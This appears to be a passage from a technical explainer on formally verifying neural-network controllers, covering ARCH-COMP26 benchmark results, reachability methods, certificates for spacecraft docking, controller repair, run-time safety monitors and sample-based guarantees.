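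ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for software that verifies control systems, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on the category's 12 problems. In one problem, a neural network has to steer a car into a small box within 10 seconds.

### The car and its starting box

The model, known as a unicycle, has four state variables: the position (x, y), the heading θ and the speed v. They follow

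dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = u₂, dv/dt = u₁ + w,

where w is an error of at most 0.0001 in either direction. Every 0.2 seconds, a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons reads the state and sets u₁ and u₂, so it makes 50 decisions before the deadline. It learned by imitating a controller that plans ahead and replans at each step.

| Variable | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| x | 9.5 to 9.55 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
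| y | −4.5 to −4.45 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| θ (radians) | 2.1 to 2.11 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| v | 1.5 to 1.51 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

If the lengths are in metres, the car starts somewhere in a 5-centimetre square, with its heading known to within 0.6 degrees and its speed to within 1 centimetre per second. Covering every position in a 20-metre square, every heading and every speed up to 2 metres per second would take about 20 billion such boxes. At eight seconds per box, checking them one after another would take about 5,000 years.

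The disturbance is small too. If the network corrected for neither, a constant error of 0.0001 would change the distance travelled in 10 seconds by 5 millimetres, while the spread in starting speeds would change it by 10 centimetres. The task therefore tests how well a tool handles uncertainty about the starting state much more than how well it handles disturbances.

### Propagating a set

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop that most such tools use. For the car, each pass through the loop covers one control period of 0.2 seconds.

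1. *Enclose the network's outputs.* Take a set X that contains every possible current state, and compute a set U that contains every control the network could choose from a state in X.
2. *Enclose the motion.* Compute a set that contains every state the car can pass through during the next 0.2 seconds, starting in X with any control in U and any allowed disturbance.
3. *Repeat.* The part of that set for the end of the period becomes the new X.

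Each set is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the final set lies inside the target, the car must therefore reach the target. To prove that the car avoids an obstacle, a tool has to show that none of the sets from step 2 touches the obstacle.

The calculation for the drifting vessel worked backwards from the target and stored values on a grid, which limits that method to a few dimensions. Forward propagation takes the controller as given and follows only the states the system can visit, so it can handle the competition's quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, but the result covers only the chosen starting set.

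### How the enclosure grows

Suppose a point on a line follows x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the target is |x| ≤ 0.1. The position halves at every step, so a point that starts between −1 and 1 reaches the target within four steps.

With interval propagation, if x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two intervals puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. This range includes the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, which can't happen because the controller outputs −0.5 at x = 1. The calculation ignores the dependence of u on x, so the interval grows by half at every step.

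A tool can keep track of how the control depends on x by writing the control as a formula in x plus a small error. For example, if it can show that the network's output is always within 0.01 of −0.5x, then the next position is within 0.01 of 0.5x.

| Step | Largest true distance for u = −0.5x | Separate intervals | Formula plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.265 |
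| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.063 | 0.081 |

The calculation in the last column proves that the system reaches its goal in four steps, but calculating with separate intervals never proves this. Wang and colleagues attribute the large errors of early tools to this loss of dependence. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, also describes these errors.

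A polynomial with an error interval is a *Taylor model*. To build one for a whole network, POLAR-Express approximates each neuron in turn. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs z between −1 and 1, the line 0.5z + 0.25 is never more than 0.25 from the true output, and a suitable parabola halves that error. If the input has the same sign throughout the set, the neuron is exactly linear and adds no error. This is one reason small starting boxes are much easier.

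A closer approximation of one layer can give a looser result for the whole network. In an example by Wang and colleagues, the closer of two approximations to an activation function produced an error interval almost twice as wide as the other did when combined with the output of the previous layer. Their tool therefore tries both and compares the combined results.

Errors also build up when a tool repeatedly encloses a rotated set in an upright box, which is called the *wrapping effect*. If an upright square is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight such turns the square is back where it started, but a box redrawn around the previous box at every turn is 16 times as wide. A tool can avoid this by combining the eight turns into one before drawing the box, and POLAR-Express applies the same idea to its error intervals.

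If the enclosure is still too loose, a tool can split the starting box into smaller boxes and propagate each one separately. The number of boxes multiplies with each variable the tool splits.

### Results on the reach tasks

A tool returns "verified" if the enclosure proves the requirement, "violated" if the tool finds a trajectory that breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise. An "unknown" result often occurs because the enclosure is too large to fit inside the target, even though every real trajectory may end there.

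All four tools ran on the same server. The table gives their times in seconds for verified tasks, and a dash means the report lists no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 8 | 11 | 7 | – |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown | – |
| Cart-pole | 227 (smaller start) | Unknown (listed as "Balancing") | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | Not verified | – |
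| Navigation, robust training | 2 | 22 | 8 | 33 |
| Cart with rotating weight, tanh network | 2 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Cart with rotating weight, sigmoid network | 5 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Single pendulum | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | Violated |

*immrax analysed a version in which the network updates the control continuously.

In the Unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach's simulations showed the car reaching the target only at the last moment, so the tool needed high precision. It split the starting box into 21 pieces and checked the reachable sets at exactly 10 seconds, because a set covering the last time interval would have been larger. It also treated the error w as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that changes during the trip, as one chosen by an opponent could.

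**Quadrotor.** The drone has to climb to a height of about 1 and be within 0.06 of that height after five seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces, which explains most of its hour of computing. JuliaReach could prove the result only for a starting box one hundredth as wide in each of six variables, or one trillionth of the volume. CORA's proof shows that JuliaReach's "unknown" came from its loose enclosure, not from a fault in the controller.

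**Cart-pole.** A cart has to balance a pole and hold the cart's position and the pole's angle within 0.001 between seconds 8 and 10. CORA succeeded after cutting the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 percent, which leaves 2.6 percent of the starting volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the enclosure error can accumulate over 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools failed because of this high frequency.

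In the navigation task, a robot must pass an obstacle and be in the goal region after six seconds. It can be controlled by either of two networks of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of nearby states at once. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first, so training can make a controller much easier to verify without making it smaller.

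Three tools verified the single-pendulum controller, and immrax found a violation. These results are compatible because the three tools analysed a network that holds each control value for 0.05 seconds, while immrax analysed one whose control changes continuously. The same weights give a different closed loop in each case, so a proof for one does not apply to the other.

The networks in this category have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The tools gave essentially the same answers as in 2025. JuliaReach became faster, taking 7 seconds on the unicycle instead of 16.

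### Aircraft advisories that fail

Another task in the competition uses networks that advise a pilot how to avoid an approaching aircraft. Every second, they output one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend". The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other aircraft and is descending. The vertical separation must be more than 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps.

The pilot can respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations, and the full requirement covers every choice. The tools instead tested two fixed rules for the pilot's choice, which simplified the problem.

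| Descent rate (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the one that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | Verified | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases, and JuliaReach agreed on the four it ran. Most violations took less than a tenth of a second to find, since one bad trajectory is enough to prove a violation. CORA also encloses each such trajectory with its set-based method, because rounding errors make an ordinary simulation unreliable as proof.

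The full requirement fails at 22.5 feet per second because some sequence of permitted responses violates it. At 19.5 feet per second, the results don't show whether the requirement holds, because a pilot who mixes the three accelerations may receive different advisories, and neither rule covers that case.

The networks do not cause the failures at the two highest rates. The strongest upward acceleration that any advisory permits is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds even if it accelerates upward at that limit from the beginning, so no controller can meet the requirement from such a start. A backward calculation over all controls would reveal this, but checking a single controller does not.

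### Repairing a controller after a failed check

If a controller fails verification but a better one might pass, an engineer can retrain it, though retraining may cause new failures elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a more local method called ReachECO.

The mistake that causes a crash may come many steps before it. In one task, a car follows another and can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, which is unrealistically strong. If the gap is closing at 60 metres per second, the car needs 18 metres to avoid a collision. At a gap of 10 metres, the cars have not touched, but no action can prevent the crash. Such states form the *losing set*, and a repair has to take effect before the car enters it.

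ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and use one fixed action in each. The verifier can look up the exact action, so it doesn't need to compute bounds on a network's outputs. Kresse and colleagues use networks that can be trained in the usual way and then converted exactly into logic circuits that act as controllers of this kind.

1. Propagate boxes of states forward until one of them might enter the unsafe set.
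2. From that box, search for a different action that can be followed by further safe actions. If there is none, go back one step and look for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
3. Give all the resulting requirements to a constraint solver, which picks one action per cell and tries to stay close to the original controller.
4. Resume the verification from the earliest step that the change affects.

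The paper proves three theorems about this procedure.

- *Soundness.* If ReachECO returns a controller certified for H steps, no trajectory of the model from the starting set enters the unsafe set during those steps. The certificate lasts forever if the boxes at some step contain all the boxes at the next.
- *Termination.* With finitely many cells, actions and steps, and a solver that always finds a solution when one exists, the procedure ends with a certified controller or with "unknown".
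- *Completeness.* If some choice of actions for the cells would pass the verifier's own tests, a version that searches every action returns a certified controller. It may still miss a safe controller that the verifier's enclosures are too coarse to certify.

The guarantee covers only avoiding the unsafe set, so a repaired car could in principle circle safely forever. In tasks with a goal, the method stops following trajectories once they enter the goal. If no boxes remain at some step, the system has reached the goal from every starting state by then, which is bounded-time reach.

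Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for the car-following task, which crashed in 12 to 33 percent of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and certified them for unlimited time from a starting region that covers about 96 percent of the relevant states from which a crash can be avoided.

| Method | Given the losing set | Certified | Time | States where the action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
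| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only new action | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining the circuit network on its failures | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining a ReLU network on its failures | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Local patches to a ReLU network | Yes | Verifier could not check it | 88 s | 1% |
| Retraining with a reward for safety | No | No | 47 s | 41% |

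The comparison is somewhat uneven because the ReLU network started out safer. The circuit controllers' average reward on their original task rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repairs.

In another task, a car had to pass two obstacles from a starting area of one square metre. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells and produced a certified controller in 42 seconds. The simulated runs almost never visited some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the changes prevent rare crashes or only compensate for loose enclosures of the car's possible states.

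The method also certified controllers for spacecraft docking. None of the three tasks includes a disturbance, so the certificates cover uncertainty about the starting state but not wind or an opponent. The search becomes slow when the fix has to come many steps before the failure. In a smaller version of the car-following task, the search took 163 seconds without information about the losing set and 3 seconds with the exact set.

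### What no algorithm can decide

Better software will not remove every "unknown". A *hybrid automaton* is a model that switches between modes, each with its own laws of motion, like a heater under a thermostat. For general hybrid automata, reachability is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can always determine whether the system can reach a given set. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) located a boundary between decidable and undecidable cases. Reachability is decidable if each variable changes independently, at a rate within limits set by the current mode, and restarts from a new value whenever those limits change.

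In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system with a neural controller reaches its goal, even if the plant simply copies the network's output into the next state. Their network imitates a *two-counter machine*, a simple computer whose program can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if the counter is zero.

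The state has three numbers: the current program line p and the two counters. A few ReLU neurons can detect whether the program is at line ℓ, for example by computing

ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1),

which is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number. The network uses such signals to carry out the right instruction, so each control step runs one line of the program. Let the target be the set of states at the program's last line. The system then reaches its target exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Six hidden layers are enough, or a single wide one if the state has more variables.

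From a single starting state, an algorithm can still confirm that the system reaches its goal by running it until it does. If the system never gets there, the algorithm may run forever without giving an answer. Testing has the same asymmetry, since no finite trial can refute the claim that the system will eventually reach its goal.

A deadline removes this obstacle for ReLU networks with a piecewise linear plant. Fifty control steps then amount to one large network with 50 copies of the controller, and the question becomes whether some allowed input produces an output in a given set. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that this question is *NP-complete*, after repairing gaps in an earlier proof. An algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

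The problem is hard because each ReLU neuron can be active or inactive. For a fixed pattern of active neurons, everything is linear and a standard solver finishes quickly, but 500 neurons have 2⁵⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, or about 10¹⁵⁰. The full problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

This describes the hardest cases. A single layer of 500 ReLU neurons with only four inputs can produce at most about 2.6 billion on/off patterns, because 500 hyperplanes divide four-dimensional space into at most that many pieces. In a starting box as small as the car's, most neurons are likely to stay on or stay off throughout. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that tests tools on such questions about networks alone. It gives 10 points for a correct proof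 or counterexample, none for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer, so a tool that cannot decide does better to return "unknown" than to guess.

The car's equations contain sines and cosines, so its motion is not piecewise linear. For such systems, *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) shows that bounded-time questions become decidable if the algorithm may be wrong about borderline cases. The user picks a small number δ, and the algorithm reports either that the system is safe up to the time limit or that some change no larger than δ would make it unsafe (*Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, 2012). For a reach task, "unsafe" means being outside the target at the deadline. A car that barely makes its deadline could get the second answer even though the exact model always arrives on time.

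Rounding also makes the same borderline cases hard to decide. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer runs the network with limited precision, and the network's output can change slightly with the order of operations. Ladner and colleagues tightened their rules in 2026 because two contradictory answers could both have counted as correct under the old tolerance. A counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfies the original conditions exactly.

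## Docking a spacecraft with a neural network

No tool solved the spacecraft docking task in the 2026 competition, although the spacecraft has only four state variables and the task covers only 40 seconds. Two years earlier, researchers had proved that neural networks always bring the same kind of spacecraft to its target eventually. The two results differ mainly in how the networks were trained and where the spacecraft starts.

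### Two spacecraft in one orbit

A passive spacecraft, the *chief*, circles the Earth, and an active one, the *deputy*, has to reach it. The coordinates (x, y) give the deputy's position relative to the chief, in metres, with x pointing away from the Earth and y along the chief's direction of travel. At short range, the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations approximate the relative motion:

d²x/dt² = 2n · dy/dt + 3n²x + Fₓ/m,

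d²y/dt² = −2n · dx/dt + F_y/m.

The deputy's mass m is 12 kg, and each thrust, Fₓ and F_y, lies between −1 and 1 newton. The constant n is 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. Full thrust along one axis gives an acceleration of 0.083 m/s². When the deputy is 10 metres from the chief and moving at 0.2 m/s, the orbital terms are nearly 200 times smaller than this acceleration, so the deputy coasts at almost constant velocity when it isn't thrusting.

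The deputy must also obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance.

The limit is about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres, 0.22 m/s at 10 metres and 0.2 m/s at the chief.

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues first trained networks of several sizes by reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 trips with each. Networks with two layers of 8, 16 or 32 neurons docked every time but obeyed the speed limit in only 11, 30 and 5 percent of trips, respectively. A network with two layers of 4 neurons always obeyed the limit but docked in only 10 percent of trips. A network with two layers of 64 neurons docked and obeyed the limit in every trip.

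### A certificate that falls at every step

To get a proof, Mandal and colleagues train a second network V as a *reach-while-avoid certificate*. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, it has to satisfy three conditions:

- V is at most β at every starting state.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the target where V is at most β, the next value of V is lower by at least ε.

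These are the conditions of the pendulum's reach-avoid supermartingale without the averages. To prove a 90 percent chance of success with noise, V had to be ten times as high in the forbidden set as at the start. Here there is no noise, so V can never rise on the way to the goal, and α only has to be slightly larger than β. Mandal and colleagues use β = 1 and α = 1.00001.

The conditions also imply a deadline. Suppose the deputy starts at x and is still outside the target after k steps. V has then fallen k times, so its value is at most V(x) − kε. If V is never negative, this requires

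k ≤ V(x)/ε.

If V can be negative, V(x) − ψ replaces V(x), where ψ is a lower bound on V. Positions outside a certain square and speeds above the limit count as unsafe, so the remaining states form a bounded set, and a continuous network always has a lower bound on such a set. Mandal and colleagues present eventual docking as a liveness property, but this argument proves the stronger guarantee that the spacecraft docks within a bounded time.

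### Checking an endless trip one step at a time

A direct proof would need about 50 copies of the controller, one per step, which Mandal and colleagues expected to be too hard for existing solvers. Each of the certificate's conditions involves at most one step, so a solver can check them without following a whole trip. To check the third condition, the solver searches for a counterexample: a safe state x outside the target, with V(x) ≤ β, whose next state is either unsafe or still outside the target, where V has not fallen by at least ε.

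This search involves one copy of the controller, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and two copies of the certificate, each with two hidden layers of 30. The total is 160 neurons, regardless of the trip's length. Because they are all ReLU neurons and the motion over one step is linear in the state and the thrust, the solver, Marabou, can either find a counterexample or prove that none exists.

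Marabou needs regions with straight edges. The original docking region is a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres, so the proof uses a square 0.7 metres wide that fits inside it. The speed limit involves lengths of vectors, which the solver approximates by projecting each vector onto many fixed directions. A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), uses 400 directions, which keeps the error in each length below 0.004 percent. The approximation never counts an unsafe state as safe. The paper also describes dividing the region into boxes and checking each separately, which turns the claim about endless time into a finite list of solver queries.

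Training and checking alternate, as they did for the pendulum, until no counterexamples remain or 12 hours have passed.

Mandal and colleagues made the training much more reliable by fixing V at −10 throughout the target and at 1.2 throughout the unsafe region, so the network only has to learn V elsewhere. They ran each version five times on starting squares of different sizes, with the deputy initially at rest.

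| Starting positions | Successes, V learned everywhere | Successes, V fixed in the target and unsafe region |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m on each axis | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Within 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Within 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Within 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Within 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Chaining several controllers covers larger squares. The first controller docks from a small square. The second starts farther out and only has to reach a state where the first certificate is at most β, because the first controller is certain to succeed from there. Each later controller hands over to the one before it in the same way.

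Five controllers covered starting positions within 11 metres on each axis. The total time was 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage. Every run that extended an existing certificate succeeded.

From rest at any of these positions, the five controllers provably bring the deputy into the docking square after finitely many steps. At every step before that, the deputy obeys the speed limit and stays within 12 metres of the chief on each axis. This guarantee covers the model only at the moments when the controller acts, and it assumes exact measurements, exact thrust and no disturbance.

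### A deadline of several years

The proven deadline is far too long to be useful. It is (β − ψ)/ε steps, where β = 1 is the upper limit on V at the start and ψ is a lower bound on V, which cannot exceed −10 because V has that value in the target. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so the deadline is at least 110 million steps for each controller. The paper does not give the length of a time step, but at one second per step this would be about three and a half years. In the earlier simulations, controllers with two layers of 16 or 32 neurons docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

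The same networks may support a shorter deadline. Training penalised any fall smaller than 10⁻⁴ at the sampled states, and only the final check used 10⁻⁷. If the solver could confirm a fall of at least 10⁻⁴ everywhere and ψ were −10, the deadline would be 110,000 steps, or about 31 hours.

A small ε also means that the proof covers only very small disturbances. Suppose the values of V at any two states differ by no more than the distance between those states. A disturbance that shifts the next state by r can then raise the next value of V by up to r, so the proof covers only shifts smaller than 10⁻⁷. Over a one-second step, a thrust error of about a millionth of a newton would cause a shift of that size. The controllers may tolerate much larger errors, but proving this would require showing that V falls for every disturbance within a given bound.

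*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) optimises the strength of the guarantee. A language model proposes numerical parameters for a controller and its certificate, a verifier checks the certificate, and the search keeps the candidates with the best proven results. The objective could be, for example, the guaranteed docking time or the largest measurement error under which docking still succeeds. The controllers are explicit formulas, such as thrust proportional to position and velocity, so the spacecraft doesn't need to run the language model.

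### Forty seconds that no tool could certify

The competition's docking task uses the same equations and speed limit but a different controller. This one has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons and acts once a second. The deputy starts between 70 and 106 metres from the chief on each axis, with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s on each axis. It has to obey the speed limit for 40 seconds but does not have to dock. A deputy starting at the nearest corner, 99 metres from the chief, could move only about 16 metres closer in that time without exceeding the limit.

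Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. Simulated trajectories looked stable, but the enclosure of the reachable states grew until it was useless. JuliaReach also returned "unknown", after 7 seconds, but succeeded when the range of each starting velocity was halved, which left a quarter of the starting volume. Their report lists no docking result for CROWN-Reach or immrax.

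*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared six tools on discrete-time versions of the competition tasks. None certified the docking task. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and the paper's own tool, CLIPPER, were inconclusive, and the other two do not support the task. CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 tasks, all except docking and the quadrotor.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, the only requirement of its kind in the competition. The starting box also leaves a margin of only 0.007 m/s, since the limit at its nearest corner is 0.403 m/s and the fastest start is 0.396 m/s. An enclosure that overestimates the thrust by 0.1 newtons on each axis can use up this margin within one second. With the halved velocities, the fastest start is only 0.198 m/s, which helps explain JuliaReach's success.

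The nonlinear formula alone is probably not the main obstacle, because Mandal and colleagues approximated it with very little error. CORA's enclosure of the position also grew rapidly, before any comparison with the speed limit.

### Why the longer claim was easier to prove

Forward propagation has to keep its enclosure of the reachable states tight through 40 control steps. A certificate only requires V to decrease slightly at each step, so there is no enclosure to grow. If a state violates this condition, training can change V, the controller or both, whereas the competition tools have to work with a fixed controller.

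The comparison doesn't show that certificates would solve the competition's task. The competition's network has 512 hidden neurons, while each controller in the proof has 40. The competition also starts the deputy much farther away and already moving. Nobody has reported a certificate for the 512-neuron network.

Other experiments suggest that training for verification matters. In the companion paper, Mandal and colleagues tried to show that after k steps either |x| + |y| or the sum of the two speeds has fallen by a fixed amount. The original controller, with two layers of 256 neurons, violated this property in many regions for every k they tested. In one example, the spacecraft it controlled moved steadily away from the chief and turned around only after many steps.

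They then trained a smaller network with a reward for reducing |x| + |y|. It passed in all 71 boxes covering positions within 25 metres and velocities within 0.2 m/s on each axis, with k between 1 and 12. The speeds cannot keep falling forever, so this proves that the deputy must at some point move closer to the chief. It does not prove docking, because the deputy could then move away again. Ruling that out requires a second property, which they did not prove.

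Three methods based on sets of states failed on the same problem. One divided the state space into cells and built a graph with an arrow wherever the deputy might move from one cell to another. If the graph has no cycles and no arrows leave the region, the deputy must reach the target. But cycles kept appearing at velocities near zero, even with smaller cells. The deputy cannot necessarily follow a cycle in the graph, because each arrow may depend on a different state within the cell.

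Kresse and colleagues succeeded with forward propagation, using controllers that apply one fixed action in each cell. Their repair method certified three controllers all the way to docking. To repair the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, the method changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 percent of the total.

### A learned value function in 13 dimensions

A spacecraft docking in three dimensions has 13 state variables: three for position, three for velocity, four for orientation and three for rotation. Computing the Hamilton-Jacobi value function on a grid with 51 points per variable would require about 10²² points. In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to approximate the function.

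Their value function V(x, t) is zero or negative exactly when the deputy, starting from x at time t, can reach the port by time T without a collision. The set of such states is called a *backward reach-avoid tube*. The network has the form

V(x, t) = (T − t) · φ(x, t) + s(x),

where φ is the part that training adjusts and s(x) is the known value at the final time. At t = T the first term vanishes, so the final condition holds exactly.

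Training φ only to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled points worked badly. The equation combines several maxima and minima, which give the network little information across most of the state space. Thorup and colleagues therefore add examples from a planner that simulates many possible trajectories and scores them. They start with short times to the deadline and move to longer ones only once the network matches the planner closely enough. At each stage, the planner starts from the network's current policy, which improves the next set of examples.

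The first test used a planar version with six variables, which could be split into smaller problems to compute its value function on grids. The network's tube contained 81 percent of the sampled states in the grid's tube and 0.15 percent of those outside it. Some of that 0.15 percent may reflect errors in the grid, but any wrongly included state would make the network's tube invalid as a guarantee.

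| Version | Docked | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 variables, 90-second limit | 99.94% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 13 variables, 120-second limit | 98.88% | 0.58% | 0.54% |

Each row comes from 10,000 simulated trips. In a smaller comparison with 13 variables, the controller docked in 99.2 percent of 500 trips and took 16 milliseconds to choose each action. A planner that used the same network to score its final states docked in 83 percent and took almost 13 seconds per action. The network trained only on the equation never docked.

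These are measured success rates. The network was trained for T = 10 seconds, but successful trips with 13 variables averaged 32 seconds in the smaller comparison, so many trips start outside the tube. For those starts, even an exact value function would show only that docking within 10 seconds is impossible. A second learned value function intervenes there to prevent collisions, but it has no proof either.

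The model has no disturbance, and the chief does not tumble. Adding a bounded disturbance would make the calculation a game between the controller and the disturbance, as in the drifting vessel example, where the disturbance was forecast error.

### Monitoring the controller in flight

In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe STARS, a US Air Force Research Laboratory programme that worked with the Stanford researchers on the docking proof. They call the proof a state-of-the-art achievement but say it also shows the limits of current methods, which work for systems with few observations and actions and relatively simple dynamics. STARS also trained networks to inspect tumbling spacecraft and to control several deputy spacecraft at once.

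For such tasks, the programme uses *run-time assurance*, a monitor that checks each command before the spacecraft carries it out. The monitor is particularly useful when a controller is too complex to verify fully in advance. STARS developed monitors for 14 constraints, including safe separation, temperature, battery charge and keeping sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun.

One type of monitor predicts where the requested command will lead and switches to a verified backup controller if the result would be unsafe. Another changes the command as little as possible. It uses a function h that is zero or positive in every safe state, and allows only commands for which

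dh/dt + γh ≥ 0,

where γ is a positive constant. As h approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative.

The docking speed limit gives a simple example. If the deputy is at distance r and moving straight toward the chief at speed v, take h = 0.2 + 2nr − v. With the orbital terms left out, an acceleration a toward the chief is allowed if

a ≤ γh − 2nv.

At r = 10 metres, v = 0.15 m/s and γ = 0.1 per second, the largest allowed acceleration is about 0.0067 m/s². If the network commands 1 newton of thrust, the monitor reduces it to about 0.08 newtons. This calculation uses the network's current command but not its internals, so it is no harder for a larger network.

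The monitor needs a model of the spacecraft and enough thrust to satisfy the inequality. One STARS project extended the method to bounded disturbances that the model omits. Some constraints, such as a limit on total fuel use, do not fit this form, so the programme enforces them with a switching monitor.

A monitor of this kind does not guarantee docking. In the model, a deputy at rest 10 metres behind the chief in the same orbit can stay there indefinitely without using thrust or breaking the speed limit. The programme also found that networks trained with a monitor can come to depend on it to correct risky commands. Penalising each intervention during training encourages safe behaviour even without the monitor.

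## A robot whose behaviour is known only from samples

The docking proofs all relied on known equations of motion. Friction and contact make such equations hard to write down for a robot arm that pushes objects across a table, so engineers learn the robot's behaviour from trials. A finite number of trials can miss important events, so a guarantee has to combine the data with an assumption about what the trials may have missed.

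### A step that trials may never show

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, ask whether samples alone can certify that a system reaches its goal with probability one. In the simplest version of their main three-state example, the system always moves from the start to a waiting state. At each step from there, it moves to the goal with an unknown probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. The system reaches the goal with probability one if ε is above zero, but waits forever if ε is zero.

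Until the first move to the goal, the data look the same in both cases. To avoid ever certifying a process that waits forever, a checker has to see that move. The probability of not seeing it in N steps is (1 − ε)ᴺ, and keeping this below an allowed error δ requires

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

If δ is 1 percent, the checker needs at least 4.6 million samples when ε is one in a million, and 4.6 billion when ε is one in a billion. Nobody knows ε beforehand, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. Allowing the checker to certify wrongly 1 percent of the time barely reduces these numbers.

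The paper also argues that no algorithm can *produce* a ranking supermartingale (a function that falls on average at every step) from a fixed number of samples. Its proof assumes that the algorithm must first sample the move to the goal. But assigning the values 2, 1 and 0 to the three states gives a ranking supermartingale for every positive ε, so an algorithm could guess these values without sampling that move.

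The argument works for a slightly different process. Suppose the system usually stays put in each of two states, A and B. In one version, rare moves lead from A to B and from B to the goal. In the other, they lead from B to A and from A to the goal. A certificate must give A the higher value in the first version and B the higher value in the second. No certificate guessed before a rare move occurs can therefore be right for both versions.

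### A known minimum probability

The difficulty disappears if the engineer knows a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible move. With p_min = 0.1, for example, if a move from the waiting state to the goal is possible, the engineer would see it within 44 steps in that state more than 99 percent of the time.

The same number also bounds the arrival time. Each state has a shortest possible path to the goal, and D is the number of steps in the longest of these paths.

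**Theorem.** If a finite-state system can reach the goal from every state, its expected hitting time is at most D/(p_min)ᴰ.

1. From any state, some path of at most D steps leads to the goal. Each step on it has probability at least p_min, so the system arrives within D steps with probability at least q = (p_min)ᴰ.
2. Divide time into blocks of D steps. A system that has not arrived by the start of a block has at least the same chance again, whatever state it is in. The probability that it is still out after k blocks is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵏ.
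3. The expected hitting time is the sum of P(τ > t) over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each block contributes at most D times the probability of being out at its start. The total is at most D · [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = D/q. ∎

With D = 10 and p_min = 0.1, the bound is 100 billion steps, which would take a robot 317 years at ten steps a second.

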